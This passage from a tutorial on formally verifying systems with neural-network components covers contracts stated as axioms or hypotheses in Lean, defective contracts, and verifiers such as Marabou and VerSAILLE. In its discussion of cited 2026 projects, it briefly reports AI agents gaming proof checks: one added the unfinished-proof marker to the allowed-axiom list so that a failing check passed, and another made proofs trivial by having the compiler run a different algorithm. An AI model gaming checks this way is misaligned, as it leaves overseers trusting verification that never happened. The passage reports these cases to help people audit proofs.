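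We can avoid the axiom by making the contract part of the type `Controller`. Lean accepts `opaque k : Controller` only after we show that some function meets the contract, as y − 2x does, so the declaration can't introduce a contradiction. But k isn't connected to any trained network, so a theorem about k is just another instance of `safe_of_contract`.

### What a wrong contract does

No function can meet the contract for the car with a sensor error of two thirds of a metre. If someone asserts that contract as an axiom anyway, they can prove a contradiction in two lines. This example omits the guard because readings of 0 and 0 satisfy it.

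```lean
axiom bad : ∀ x y, |net x y + 2*x - y| < 0
theorem oops : 2 = 5 := absurd (bad 0 0) (not_lt.mpr (abs_nonneg _))
```

Every other statement in the development is now provable, even those unrelated to the car. Lean's *Axioms* chapter gives a similar proof of 2 = 5 and warns that Lean can't check whether new axioms are consistent.

Axioms that are each consistent alone can also contradict each other when combined. Suppose a second team, concerned about passenger comfort, adds an axiom that `net` never changes the velocity by more than 1. Some functions meet this limit and others meet the original contract with its tolerance of 1.25, but no function meets both, because at readings of 3 and 0 the original contract requires an output below −4.75. Anyone who imports both files can therefore prove any statement.

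The impossible contract does much less harm as a hypothesis. With a tolerance of zero, `safe_of_contract` is still a true theorem, but nobody can apply it because nobody can supply the proof `h`. The rest of the development is unaffected.

If the deployed network doesn't meet the contract but some other function does, neither form leads to a contradiction, and both give a valid theorem that doesn't apply to the real car. The hypothesis form has the advantage that anyone who uses the theorem must claim, when they use it, that the network meets the contract.

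SPARK's developers faced the same danger. When a program calls a function inside an assertion or another contract, the tool uses a global axiom that the function's postcondition holds for every permitted input. AdaCore gives the example of a function with the postcondition `False`, whose axiom makes everything provable. Early releases therefore generated no such axioms for ordinary functions. The developers later allowed them for functions that are not mutually recursive. They argued that the tool also verifies each function's body, which exposes a wrong postcondition unless the function fails to terminate. This check doesn't cover a neural network whose body is outside SPARK.

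### What an axiom listing shows and omits

Lean's command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. The list for `car_safe` includes `net` and `net_ok`. The list for `safe_of_contract` contains at most Lean's three standard axioms: that equivalent statements are equal, that we may pick an element from any non-empty type, and a rule about quotients. Both proofs assume the same thing about the controller, but the assumption appears only in the first list.

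People often cite the listing as evidence that a proof is complete. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* chapter recommends it for finding unfinished proofs and custom axioms, but treats the meaning of the theorem's statement as a separate question. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a checklist for people who announce a proof, also separates whether the proof uses only the standard axioms from whether it proves what its author claims. The phrase "only the standard axioms" describes the steps between the hypotheses and the conclusion. *A Lean 4 Verification Report for Completing the Arakawa–Moreau Conjecture* (2026) describes its own result as conditional on exactly the hypotheses stated in its theorem signatures.

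Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE*, had this problem on a large scale. Their AI agents wrote 126,367 lines of Lean to prove a theorem from quantum complexity theory. When an issue tracker flagged an unfinished proof in the axiom list, the team turned the missing premise into an explicit hypothesis and began auditing the axioms automatically. The premise was still unproved, but an axiom audit could no longer detect it. In another case, an agent put the missing steps of a lemma into a structure, and the lemma's proof returned one of the structure's fields.

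One assumption in an early draft was false. It required a certain matrix to be at least as large as the identity, but in a one-by-one example the matrix is ½. The assumption therefore could not be proved for the lemmas that depended on it. To catch such cases, the team wrote one scanner for hypotheses that resemble the conclusion and another for suspicious names such as "Package" and "Assumptions". When the team ran the second scanner over old versions of the project, it flagged 63 declarations on 6 May 2026 and none from 11 May, the day it became a compulsory check.

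A contract is an unproved claim on which the whole proof depends, but it belongs in the theorem as a hypothesis. A scanner can't distinguish a deliberate contract from a gap in the proof, so a person has to read the theorem statement and every definition it uses.

Some projects state some assumptions as axioms and others as hypotheses. *Improving Analytic Constants via Interpretable AI-Guided Lean Proof Refinement (2026)* lists six axioms for one of its results: Lean's three standard axioms, a numerical inequality computed outside Lean, and two further assumptions. Facts taken from an earlier paper enter as hypotheses, so they don't appear in the list. A reader who checks only the list may mistake it for the full set of assumptions.

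Stating every cited or unproved result as a named hypothesis, never as an axiom, avoids this. *KAPPA* (She and Wang, 2026) describes software that follows this convention and uses AI agents to check the proofs in statistics papers. A clean axiom list then confirms that the theorem's statement contains all the assumptions. The software also reports which hypotheses a proof uses. In one test, a corollary cited an earlier lemma, but the report showed that the proof never used it, and the software dropped the condition. The same report would be useful for a system theorem. If a safety proof never uses the contract, either the system is safe whether or not the network meets it, or the model of the system has a mistake.

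The argument for using axioms is that the proof tool lists them automatically, without omitting any, however deep in the development they are. Lean can also make a build fail when the list changes. But the list depends on the particular proof. *Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4* (2026) found that a first proof relied on an extra axiom only because an automatic simplification step used it. Somebody also has to protect the list of expected axioms. In Lu and colleagues' project, an agent added the marker for unfinished proofs to that list to make a failing check pass, and an audit found the change fourteen minutes later.

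The Lean reference recommends a tool called comparator for checking proofs from untrusted sources. A person writes the theorem's statement in a trusted file, and the tool checks that the submitted proof establishes exactly that statement. This check catches hypotheses added later, but not a bad contract in the trusted file.

### Equal inputs, equal outputs

Like Lemma 1, every version so far assumes that equal inputs give equal outputs. This assumption isn't written in the code, but a solver applies it automatically to every uninterpreted function.

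Language models usually break the rule that the same input always gives the same output, because they choose each word at random, using probabilities they compute. A network with internal memory also breaks it, since its output depends on earlier inputs too. Parallel execution can make other networks break it, because it can change the order in which numbers are added, and rounding makes the sum depend on that order. In standard double precision, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1.

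For an example of the harm, take a program that asks a model m to answer a question q and checks the answer before sending it:

```lean
if allowed (m q) then send (m q) else refuse
```

Suppose a program calls a model m once to check its answer, and if the answer is allowed, calls m again and sends the second answer. If m is a function in Lean, both calls return the same answer, so we can prove without any contract that the program sends only allowed answers. A sampled language model can return a different answer the second time, so the real program can send an answer it never checked. Calling the model once, storing the answer, and checking and sending the stored copy fixes this. But the two programs are equal in Lean's logic when m is a function, so no proof about them can distinguish the safe one from the unsafe one.

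The car's safety proof never uses the hidden rule. Each step needs only the bound on the current output, so we can easily state the contract without a function by replacing c with a relation R, where `R x y a` means that the component may return a when the readings are x and y.

```lean
def MeetsContractR (R : ℚ → ℚ → ℚ → Prop) : Prop :=
  ∀ x y a, |x| ≤ 3.25 → |y| ≤ 3.25 → R x y a →
    |a + 2*x - y| < 1.25
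```

The safety property then needs one more sequence, for the outputs the component returned, and the induction works as before. One new danger is that a relation may allow no output for some readings. The component then meets the contract trivially for those readings, and the model contains no runs in which the car continues from them. If that matters, the contract should also require at least one output for every permitted pair of readings.

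Another repair keeps the function but gives it an extra input, a seed s that stands for whatever else affects the output. The contract must then hold for every seed, and different calls must be allowed to use different seeds. The Agda model of the car already handles wind and sensor error this way. An oracle supplies a wind shift and a sensor error at each step, and the theorem covers every permitted list of them. For a network with memory, the extra input is the stored state, and the function must also return the new state. For parallel arithmetic, the extra input is the order of the additions, which can remain unknown if the contract holds for every order.

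Relations and seeds both cover the worst case, which may be too strict for a sampled language model that gives almost any text some small probability. The component can instead return a probability distribution over outputs, with a contract such as "for every permitted input, the output is within the tolerance with probability at least 1 − ε". The system theorem then gives a bound of N × ε on the probability of at least one violation over N steps. With ε at one in a million and ten decisions a second, the bound for an hour's drive is 3.6%. The bound eventually passes 100% as N grows, so this contract can't show that the car never leaves the road.

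Seeds and probabilities can also be combined. *Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies when to interrupt an AI agent, and uses a sample point ω to fix an entire run, including the initial request and every response from the environment. Only the choice of ω is random. However, the paper writes the agent as a function of the history alone, so the agent takes the same action whenever the history is the same. This doesn't affect the monitors in the paper, which only observe completed steps. A proof about a program that calls a sampled model twice would need ω, or a fresh part of it for each call, as an input to the model.

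## Finding contracts that are contradictory, false or empty

A proof assistant assumes the contract, so someone has to check it separately. The car in the cross-wind can illustrate the possible faults in a contract. Its contract requires |c(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25 whenever the current reading x and the previous reading y are both within 3.25 metres of the centre line.

### Four defects

A contract is *inconsistent* if no function can satisfy it. The second team's comfort limit of 1 made the car's contract inconsistent, and much looser limits do the same. Suppose the steering can change the car's velocity by at most 5 per step, and an engineer adds this limit as an axiom. At readings of 3.25 and −3.25, the contract requires an output below −8.5, which the new axiom rules out, so everything is provable again. Every limit up to 8.5 makes the contract inconsistent, while with a higher limit some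 function satisfies both axioms.

A contract is *false* if some function satisfies it but the deployed component does not. Suppose the contract omits the domain guard and so covers all readings, but the real controller keeps its output between −10 and 10. At readings of 10 and 0, the controller cannot produce the output below −18.75 that the contract requires. The contract is still consistent, because the formula y − 2x meets it at every reading. A contradiction appears only when somebody adds the true statement that the output stays between −10 and 10. Since any false axiom about a component conflicts with the fact that refutes it, an engineer can make the whole development inconsistent by documenting the component more fully.

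A contract is *too weak* if some function meets it and still makes the system unsafe. With a tolerance of 1.5 instead of 1.25, the contract allows the controller y − 2x + 1.4. Suppose the car is on the centre line for two steps and the sensor then reads 0.25. The controller returns 0.9, which moves the car to 0.9. The sensor now reads 0.65 and the controller returns 0.35. The wind shifts by 1, and the car lands at 3.15, which is off the road.

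A contract is *empty* if its input condition never arises. Suppose a hand-written controller steers near the centre by returning y − 2x, and the network takes over when x ≤ −2 or x ≥ 2. Someone mistakenly writes "and" instead of "or" in this condition, both in the contract and in the program that decides when to call the network. No number satisfies both inequalities, so every function meets the contract, even one that steers off the road. The system proof still succeeds because the hand-written controller does all the steering.

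| Defect | Example | What happens in the proof assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent | Output limited to 5 | The proof succeeds, and so would a proof of False |
| False of the component | No guard, output limited to 10 | The proof succeeds, and no contradiction exists |
| Too weak | Tolerance of 1.5 | Nobody can complete the proof |
| Empty | "And" in place of "or" | The proof succeeds without using the network |

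Only a contract that is too weak blocks the system proof. A proof assistant can also expose a contradictory or empty contract, but only if someone states the right theorem. Detecting a false contract requires information about the actual component.

### Exhibiting a witness

The cheapest check is to write down one function that meets the contract. This *witness* proves that the contract is not contradictory.

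```lean
theorem has_witness : ∃ c, MeetsContract c :=
  ⟨fun x y => y - 2*x, by
    intro x y _ _
    show |y - 2*x + 2*x - y| < 1.25
    have h : y - 2*x + 2*x - y = 0 := by ring
    rw [h]; norm_num⟩
```

If several axioms describe the same component, one function must satisfy all of them. For the contract together with an output limit of 10, y − 2x clipped to between −10 and 10 is a witness. Within the guard, the absolute value of y − 2x is at most 9.75, so clipping changes nothing there. With a limit of 5, the search for a witness fails, and the readings at which it fails show where the contract and the limit conflict.

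The proof of `has_witness` must not use the axiom it is meant to test. In a file that contains `net_ok`, the pair `⟨net, net_ok⟩` proves the theorem in one step, but only by assuming what we want to check. We can rule this out by putting the witness in a file that doesn't import the axioms, or by confirming that `net_ok` is not in the theorem's axiom list.

In *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) recommend the same check for axioms about code outside Rocq. In their example, someone declares a natural number below 10 but mistypes the condition as n < 0. No natural number is negative, so the declaration implies False. A lemma stating that some natural number meets the condition would have caught the error, because nobody could have proved it.

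In their second example, an axiom passes this check but is false of the linked code. The axiom states that an external function always returns at least 3, but the function linked into the program returns 0. The axiom is consistent because a function that always returns 3 would satisfy it. Using the axiom, Rocq proves that a certain comparison is always true, but the compiled program evaluates it as false.

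### Trying to refute the contract

If no witness turns up, the next step is to look for a contradiction. We can load all the axioms and try to prove False, or leave the axioms out and try to prove that no function meets the contract:

```lean
theorem no_such_controller :
    ¬ ∃ c, MeetsContract c ∧ ∀ x y, |c x y| ≤ 5 := ...
```

The second form is safer to keep because it is an ordinary true theorem and records exactly which requirements conflict. Automatic tools can do some of the searching. *AXLE* (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, 2026) describes a public Lean service with a tool that looks for a counterexample to a statement or a proof of its negation. A failed search does not rule out a contradiction, which may be hard to find.

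*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) used refutations to find errors on a larger scale. Vero is a benchmark for AI agents that write verified software, built from 43 software projects translated into Lean. Each of its 2,705 specifications is stated as a property of an arbitrary implementation, much as `MeetsContract` is a property of an arbitrary controller. During development, agents could submit a machine-checked proof that the reference code violated its specifications, that no implementation could meet a given specification, or that several specifications conflicted although each could be met alone. People then compared every refutation with the original source code.

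The refutations exposed 38 defective specifications in 9 of the 43 projects, plus six groups of specifications that no implementation could satisfy together. Seventeen of the 38 lacked a condition on their inputs or operations, the same mistake as leaving out the car's guard. Another 18 came from mistranslated definitions, 16 of them in a single project, so there were fewer than 38 independent mistakes. Ye and colleagues also left out projects they audited but could not bring to release quality, so such defects may be more common in first drafts than this count indicates.

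One conflict closely resembles the car with limited steering. In the Base64 text encoding, "=" pads the end of a message. One specification required a function to recognise "=" as padding, and another required the same function to reject every character between "9" and "A" in the character table, a range that includes "=". Each requirement looks reasonable alone, and the pair had passed type-checking and manual review. An agent proved the contradiction with one line of arithmetic.

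In another project, seven specifications about bitmasks (lists of bits) lacked a condition. Three of them stated that combining two bitmasks preserves the length of the first, which is false when the second is shorter. The other four compared counts of bits that can become too large for a 64-bit number. The first attempt to repair those four was also wrong, and a second auditing agent rejected it. After the final repair, Ye and colleagues proved that the reference code meets all seven specifications. This is stronger evidence for the repair than showing that the old counterexample no longer works.

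Of the two agents that did the auditing, one found 33 defects and the other 30, with 25 in common, for a combined 38. Using the method biologists use to estimate a fish population from two catches, we calculate a total of about 40, which would leave two undiscovered. This method assumes that the searches were independent, but a defect that is easy for one agent to find is probably easy for the other, so more may remain. Ye and colleagues add that they cannot tell from their audit whether a satisfiable specification is the one somebody intended.

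### Confirming that the input condition arises

Every function meets an empty contract, so the contract always has a witness and nobody can refute it. To detect one, we have to check whether its condition ever holds. In *Verifying Verified Code* (2021), Priya, Zhou and colleagues re-examined a C library from Amazon Web Services (AWS) that the company had verified with 169 small proofs, each about one function. One proof about a priority queue confused "and" with "or" in a branch condition. The condition could never be true, so the proof never checked the property inside the branch. Priya and colleagues found the mistake with vacuity detection, which tests whether execution can reach each assertion. It had been there for at least two years, and apparently nobody had noticed a coverage report showing that the assertion never ran.

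A condition can also be satisfiable but never hold when the system runs. Suppose the hand-written controller steers the car for readings up to 2 and the network steers it for anything larger. A reading of 2.5 would satisfy the network's condition. But when the output is exactly y − 2x, the car stays within 1.75 metres of the centre line, so no reading exceeds 2 and the network never runs. To rule this out, we need to find a run of the whole system in which the condition holds. This is easy for the original contract, because a car that starts on the centre line with no wind and no sensor error has readings of 0 and 0, which satisfy the guard. A run with readings near 3.25 would be more informative, because it would show that the model includes the difficult cases.

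Assumptions about a program's environment can also make a check empty. Priya and colleagues at first modelled memory requests as always succeeding, which made some assertions unreachable. When they allowed requests to fail, a proof that had passed produced a counterexample, which revealed an error in the definition of a valid byte buffer. The definition tested the buffer's length instead of its capacity. This was weaker than the right definition, so every correct buffer satisfied it and unit tests had not exposed the error. Their report led AWS to review all its proofs made with the same tool, and it found many more problems.

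### Changing the contract on purpose

Programmers test a test suite by making small changes to the program, called mutations, and seeing whether any test fails. We can do the same with a contract and see whether the system proof fails. The results for the car, by our own calculation, should be:

| Change to the contract | System proof | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance 1.5 instead of 1.25 | Fails | The car can reach 3.15 |
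| "≤" instead of "<" | Fails | The car can reach exactly 3 |
| Guard covers readings up to 3 only | Fails | Larger readings occur, and the output is then unlimited |
| Tolerance 1 instead of 1.25 | Succeeds | The contract is stricter |
| No guard | Succeeds | The contract is stricter |

If the proof still succeeds after one of the first three changes, something is wrong with its assumptions. For example, someone may have typed the limit on the sensor error as −0.25. The absolute value of the error can't be negative, so the model contains no runs, and the car counts as "safe" with any controller. The proof would then succeed even with the contract deleted.

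The last two rows show the limits of this method. Because the system proof can expose only contracts that are too weak, a team that judges its contract solely by whether the proof succeeds will tend to accept contracts that guarantee more than the component can deliver. The team needs evidence about the component to catch these.

### Running the contract against the component

Property-based testing provides the simplest such evidence. Software generates many inputs and checks whether each output has a stated property. For the car, a test picks two readings within the guard, runs the controller on them and computes |c(x, y) + 2x − y|. If the result is 1.25 or more, the contract is false for that controller.

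Whether a test finds a violation can depend heavily on how it picks its readings. For example, a controller that returns y − 2x, capped at 8.4 in size, breaks the contract only near two corners of the permitted range, where one reading is close to 3.25 and the other close to −3.25. We calculate that about one random pair in 8,450 from this range reveals the fault, whereas testing the four corners reveals it immediately. With no guard and a limit of 10, about 44% of random pairs between −10 and 10 violate the contract. Random testing therefore catches a forgotten guard quickly but can easily miss a rare failure inside the guard, so we need a neural-network verifier to find such failures.

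Restricting a proof to too narrow a range of inputs can hide an error. One AWS proof covered a function that multiplies two numbers and reports when the result is too large for 64 bits. The assertion mistakenly tested whether their sum was too large. To save time, the proof had restricted one of the numbers to 0 or the largest 64-bit value, and the wrong assertion holds for those two values. Priya and colleagues removed the restriction and got a counterexample. AWS then corrected the assertion, but according to Priya and colleagues, the new version compares a built-in operation of the verification tool with itself, so it doesn't test the library's own code.

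The most relevant finding by Priya and colleagues concerns AWS's verification of code that loops over a hash table (a structure for looking up stored entries). AWS had replaced the function that deletes an entry with a simplified version, which serves the same purpose in that proof as a contract does for a learned component. The simplified version didn't reduce the table's count of entries. When Priya and colleagues put the real function back, the count became negative, because the specification also wrongly allowed a table to start with more entries than its count. The faulty simplified version had hidden this second error. With a large network, we can't put the real component back into the proof, but we can run the complete program with the network in place and check every assumption of the proof during the run.

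Errors like these also occur where verified code meets the outside world. In their 2017 paper *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems with machine-checked proofs. By reading code and testing, they found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results to clients. The bugs came from violated assumptions, mostly at the interface between verified and unverified parts. Their testing toolkit for these interfaces could detect 13 of the 16.

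CompCert, a C compiler verified in Rocq, has avoided one source of such errors by having no axioms in its source code about how external functions behave, according to Monniaux and Boulmé. They argue that such axioms defeat the purpose of verified software. CompCert does call untrusted code, for example to decide which values to keep in the processor's registers, but its proof doesn't assume that the answers are right, and the compiler can check them. Monniaux and Boulmé also describe errors in CompCert's formal model of the C language. One mistake about the scope of variable names gave an array three bytes where the C standard requires four.

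CompCert has no contract axioms, so we can't use its record to judge how risky they are. It does show that a project can do without them when answers are easy to check. The car's contract is easy to check because it is a line of arithmetic on two readings and an output, but checking TaxiNet's estimates would require knowing where the plane really is.

### Recording where each axiom came from

The remaining check is to list every axiom and give a reason to believe it. Lean can list the axioms a proof uses, but it doesn't give reasons to believe them, and a clean list can be misleading even when the program also passes tests. Ye and colleagues describe an agent that had to write a shortest-path program and prove it correct. For the proof, the agent defined the function as whatever the right answer is, and it instructed Lean's compiler to run a real algorithm instead. The correctness proofs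 were then trivial and used no unusual axioms. The program also agreed with the reference code on 20,440 generated graphs, but the proofs didn't cover the algorithm that actually ran.

Two projects from 2026 attach a source to each axiom. *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (Ren, 2026) describes a system in which a language model answers questions about data tables and must prove each answer in Lean. The model looks up values through tools, and after each successful lookup, ordinary software outside the model writes the result into the Lean file as an axiom and logs the call. Other axioms, prepared and audited in advance for each table, link cell contents to claims about the world. The model cannot add axioms of its own, and a separate script can confirm that every axiom used to prove an answer is on the permitted list. Ren proves that if only permitted axioms are used, every observation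 used in a "verified" answer comes from a logged tool call.

One of Ren's experiments shows that this guarantees little about the world. He altered real tables to contradict well-known facts, for instance by setting Italy's economic output to 50 dollars, and asked 20 comparison questions. The system followed the altered table all 20 times, while the language model Claude Sonnet, with the same tools but no proof requirement, did so 16 times. The test measured faithfulness to the source, so this was the intended behaviour, but it means that the system labelled answers as verified, with a complete record of their origin, when the data was wrong. Ren also acknowledges that a mistaken link between cells and claims can lead the system to certify a wrong conclusion.

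Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, sorts assumptions by how they might eventually be removed. Lean's own axioms stay. Standard mathematics missing from Lean's library can be proved later, and some assumptions about cryptography can in principle be proved too. No proof can replace the last group, which consists of judgements by trained models or human experts. Koomullil's software has five of these, and for each he specifies what it asserts, what evidence should support it, which inputs the evidence covers and how often to repeat the evaluation.

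One of the five is the assumption that repeated samples from a language model are statistically independent. To support it, an operator must keep a log showing that nothing carries over from one sample to the next, and must check this on every call. Another assumption is that a model correctly judges whether a document supports or contradicts a claim. To support this one, the operator must test the model on a labelled set from the same field, and repeat the test every month and whenever the model or the document collection changes. Koomullil states that this makes the dependence on such judgements auditable but does not eliminate it.

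Koomullil's results also show that proofs that use no axioms do not guarantee safety. The certificates for actions by AI agents use none. In a controlled test, the checker built on them blocked 67% of the unsafe actions he injected, against 28% for a simple list of forbidden commands. The proofs were valid, but the other third got through because the hand-written conditions defining a safe action did not cover them.

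A similar record for the car would name the network file and verifier run that support the contract, and the calibration that supports the sensor limit of 0.25. Suppose a laboratory calibrated the sensor at room temperature, but its error reaches 0.3 in frost. The limit would then be false even though every entry in the record was accurate. But a mechanic could see from the record that nobody had measured the sensor in the cold.

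## Proving that a particular network meets the contract

A contract that passes these checks must still be proved for the particular trained network. For the car, this means proving that the controller satisfies |c(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25 whenever both readings are within 3.25 metres of the centre line. A neural-network verifier can do this, but the contract is in metres and the verifier works with the network's rescaled numbers.

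### From metres to network inputs

The car's software adds 4 to each reading, divides the sum by 8, and passes the converted readings X and Y to the network. The guard |x| ≤ 3.25 becomes 0.09375 ≤ X ≤ 0.90625, and Y has the same limits. Substituting x = 8X − 4 and y = 8Y − 4 into the guarantee's expression c + 2x − y gives c + 16X − 8Y − 4, so the network must keep c + 16X − 8Y between 2.75 and 5.25.

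A mistake in this conversion is easy to miss. Suppose someone converts the guard by dividing by 8 but forgets to add 4. The limits become −0.40625 and 0.40625, which correspond to readings from −7.25 to −0.75 metres. The verifier might confirm the guarantee on that range, even though it excludes a car on the centre line. The system proof uses metres, so it would still succeed. This is a small example of the embedding gap, in which both proofs are correct but concern different properties.

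Vehicle's compiler does the conversion automatically. The user supplies the rescaling as an ordinary function, and the compiler eliminates x and y, leaving conditions on the network's inputs and output. Daggitt and colleagues use two standard methods, Gaussian elimination for equations and Fourier–Motzkin elimination for linear inequalities, which removes a variable by combining the inequalities in pairs. The car's output can be too low or too high, so the compiler produces two queries for the verifier Marabou. Marabou searches for permitted inputs with c + 16X − 8Y ≤ 2.75 in the first query and c + 16X − 8Y ≥ 5.25 in the second. The contract holds if neither query has a solution. If Marabou finds a solution, Vehicle converts it back into metres, so X = 0.5 and Y = 0.75 would appear as readings of 0 and 2.

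The same file also helps train the network, because networks often fail to learn such a property from data alone. Vehicle translates the contract into a loss function, which measures how badly the network breaks the contract. In a simple version for the car, the loss would be zero while |c(x, y) + 2x − y| is below 1.25 and would otherwise be the amount above 1.25, so a value of 1.75 would give a loss of 0.5. Training samples readings within the guard and adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss.

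A loss of zero on the sampled readings doesn't prove that the network meets the contract on other readings. Daggitt and colleagues say that guaranteeing a network meets its specification after this kind of training is an open problem, so the verifier still has to run. They did prove in Agda that the loss function and the verifier queries express equivalent properties, so the network is trained towards the same property that the verifier checks. The compiler's remaining output is the Agda code with the postulated controller, where the contract is again in metres for use in the system proof.

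### How a verifier reaches its answer

Most neural-network verifiers handle networks of ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron computes max(0, z), which is its input z if z is positive and zero otherwise. Two ReLU neurons are enough to build the ideal controller for the car. The first computes max(0, y − 2x) and the second computes max(0, 2x − y). The controller's output c is the first minus the second, which always equals y − 2x, so c + 2x − y is always zero.

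The fastest way to check the contract is to carry ranges through the network. If we ignore the rescaling, y − 2x lies between −9.75 and 9.75 within the guard. Each neuron therefore returns a value between 0 and 9.75, and the output lies between −9.75 and 9.75. Adding 2x − y, which has the same range, gives −19.5 to 19.5. These limits are correct but too wide to prove a bound of 1.25, because the calculation lets the neurons and the readings vary independently.

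Splitting into cases by the sign of y − 2x solves the problem. If y − 2x is positive or zero, the second neuron returns 0, and if it is negative, the first neuron returns 0. In both cases the network's output is the linear formula y − 2x, and the quantity in the contract is exactly zero.

A network with N ReLU neurons can have up to 2ᴺ combinations of zero and positive neurons, far too many to check one by one. Verifiers reduce the number by computing tighter bounds that track how neurons depend on the inputs, and by splitting only on neurons that can switch between zero and positive inside the guard. Proof time depends largely on how many of these neurons remain.

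### Getting the contract from a control envelope

The car's contract only adds multiples of the readings and the output, and Vehicle reports an error if a specification multiplies two variables together. Many physical systems need such products, such as a car whose braking distance grows with the square of its speed. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, by Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, presents a method called VerSAILLE that handles contracts with these products and also generates contracts from an existing safety proof. Differential dynamic logic describes programs that mix computing steps with differential equations, so the proof doesn't have to divide time into steps as the Agda model of the car does.

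Their running example is adaptive cruise control. One car follows another that drives at a constant speed, and the gap between them must never close. A network receives the gap and the relative speed and chooses an acceleration at least once every T seconds. The method has four steps:

1. **Prove a control envelope safe.** The envelope, which lists the actions allowed in each state, here always permits full braking. It permits zero acceleration if one condition on the gap and the speed holds, and any other acceleration within the car's limits if a second condition holds. Somebody proves in KeYmaera X, a proof assistant for this logic, that the gap stays positive for every permitted choice, however often the control loop repeats. The proof rests on an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and remains true after every repetition.
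2. **Extract a monitor formula.** A procedure called ModelPlex turns the envelope into a formula about the current state and the new acceleration, which holds only for choices that the envelope permits. (Software can also check this formula while a controller runs.)
3. **Verify the network.** The contract is "if the invariant holds, the network's choice satisfies the monitor formula." The verifier searches for a state that satisfies the invariant but in which the network's choice breaks the formula.
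4. **Transfer the safety proof.** A *mirror program* expresses the network's exact behaviour in the logic. If the verifier finds no violation, everything the mirror program does in an invariant state is something the envelope permits. The envelope is safe for all its choices, so the system remains safe when the mirror program replaces it.

The invariant serves as the domain guard, so the network's behaviour after a collision doesn't matter. A general theorem covers the last step for every network built from a wide class of neurons, so nobody has to reason about the mirror program's weights inside the logic. That theorem is the pen-and-paper link that Daggitt and colleagues mentioned when comparing this work with their own.

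To show what the monitor formula has to rule out, we worked out the conditions for a simple case. Let the following car approach the other at w metres per second, choose acceleration a for T seconds, and then brake as hard as it can, at B. If it is still closing in after those T seconds, the gap must exceed

wT + aT²/2 + (w + aT)²/(2B).

The first two terms are the distance the car gains on the other before it can choose again, and the last is the braking distance from its new speed. For w = 10, T = 1 and B = 5, the results are:

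| Acceleration for the next second | Metres gained in that second | Braking distance afterwards | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 (full braking) | 7.5 | 2.5 | 10 |
| −3 | 8.5 | 4.9 | 13.4 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | 11 | 14.4 | 25.4 |

At a gap of 22 metres, the network may brake or hold its speed but may not accelerate at 2. It can still choose among the safe options to improve comfort or fuel economy, which is the reason for using a network.

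### Polynomial contracts and the Mosaic procedure

The formula above contains squares, but standard verifiers accept only linear conditions in a fixed logical form. Teuber and colleagues therefore added a procedure called Mosaic, which prepares the query for an existing verifier and checks its answers.

Mosaic first divides the input space into regions where the query has the form the verifier needs, and replaces each curved condition with conservative straight-line approximations. The verifier then searches each region for violations. Because of the approximations, it may report a violation where the exact condition holds. Mosaic therefore checks each reported violation against the exact polynomial condition. A ReLU network is linear around any single input, so near the reported violation Mosaic can replace the whole network with one linear formula. This leaves only the network's inputs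 as unknowns for a general-purpose solver.

If the underlying tools are correct, Mosaic therefore reports a violation if and only if one exists within the given input ranges, at least for exact arithmetic. The division into regions also reduces the number of queries. In the aircraft study described next, Mosaic produced about 19,000, whereas a straightforward rewriting could have produced up to 39 trillion.

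### Results for airborne collision avoidance

Teuber and colleagues applied the method to published networks that advise pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft approaches. Each network has six hidden layers of 45 neurons and chooses one of nine advisories, and the previous advisory determines which network is used. They reused an envelope that Jeannin and co-workers had already proved safe. They considered only intruders in level flight, 6 to 40 seconds before a possible near-collision, and left out the "clear of conflict" advisory. The analysis ran on a laptop processor.

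| Previous advisory | Result | Hours for full analysis | Regions with violations | Hours to first violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | 0.35 | none | – |
| Do not descend | Safe | 0.28 | none | – |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 5.45 | 49,428 | 0.04 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 5.18 | 34,658 | 0.08 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 | Unsafe | 4.05 | 5,360 | 0.97 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 | Unsafe | 4.89 | 11,323 | 0.36 |
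| Strengthen descent to 2,500 | Unsafe | 3.66 | 5,259 | 1.39 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 | Unsafe | 4.45 | 7,846 | 0.53 |

The two safe results cover every encounter that starts within the invariant, with no time limit. Proving the "do not climb" network safe required Mosaic's exact check, because approximation alone produced false violations. Both results depend on the intruder flying level. When Teuber and colleagues allowed it to climb or descend, a partial search found violations for these two networks as well.

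In one of the unsafe cases, the network told the pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, then to descend at the same rate. The aircraft came dangerously close six seconds later, although a different advisory would have prevented this. A contract derived from an envelope may forbid some harmless actions, so a breach of the envelope doesn't always lead to danger. The list of regions is still useful, because developers can retrain the network on them or hand control to a fallback there.

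The method took between 47 and 300 seconds for cruise-control networks. In a third study, Teuber and colleagues trained a network to steer an airship in wind. The network performed very well on average, and only verification revealed that it was unsafe in large parts of its input space, where it would take an unlikely gust to cause a failure.

### Exact arithmetic and the deployed network

All these proofs are about the network as computed in exact arithmetic. Many verifiers account for rounding, but only to ensure that their own calculations correctly bound the exact result. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call this theoretical soundness. They prove that it does not imply practical soundness, which requires the bounds to cover every output the deployed network can produce on its actual hardware and software.

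They also tested eight well-known verifiers, one of them in three configurations, on versions of a handwritten-digit classifier that they had built to behave differently in different computing environments. One version classified 98.11% of test images correctly at one numerical precision and 0.11% at another. Another, running in PyTorch on a graphics processor, scored 0.11% when given one image at a time and 98.11% when given ten at once. None of the verifiers was practically sound, because each certified at least two of the altered networks as robust for some images even though a possible way of running those networks gives the wrong answer.

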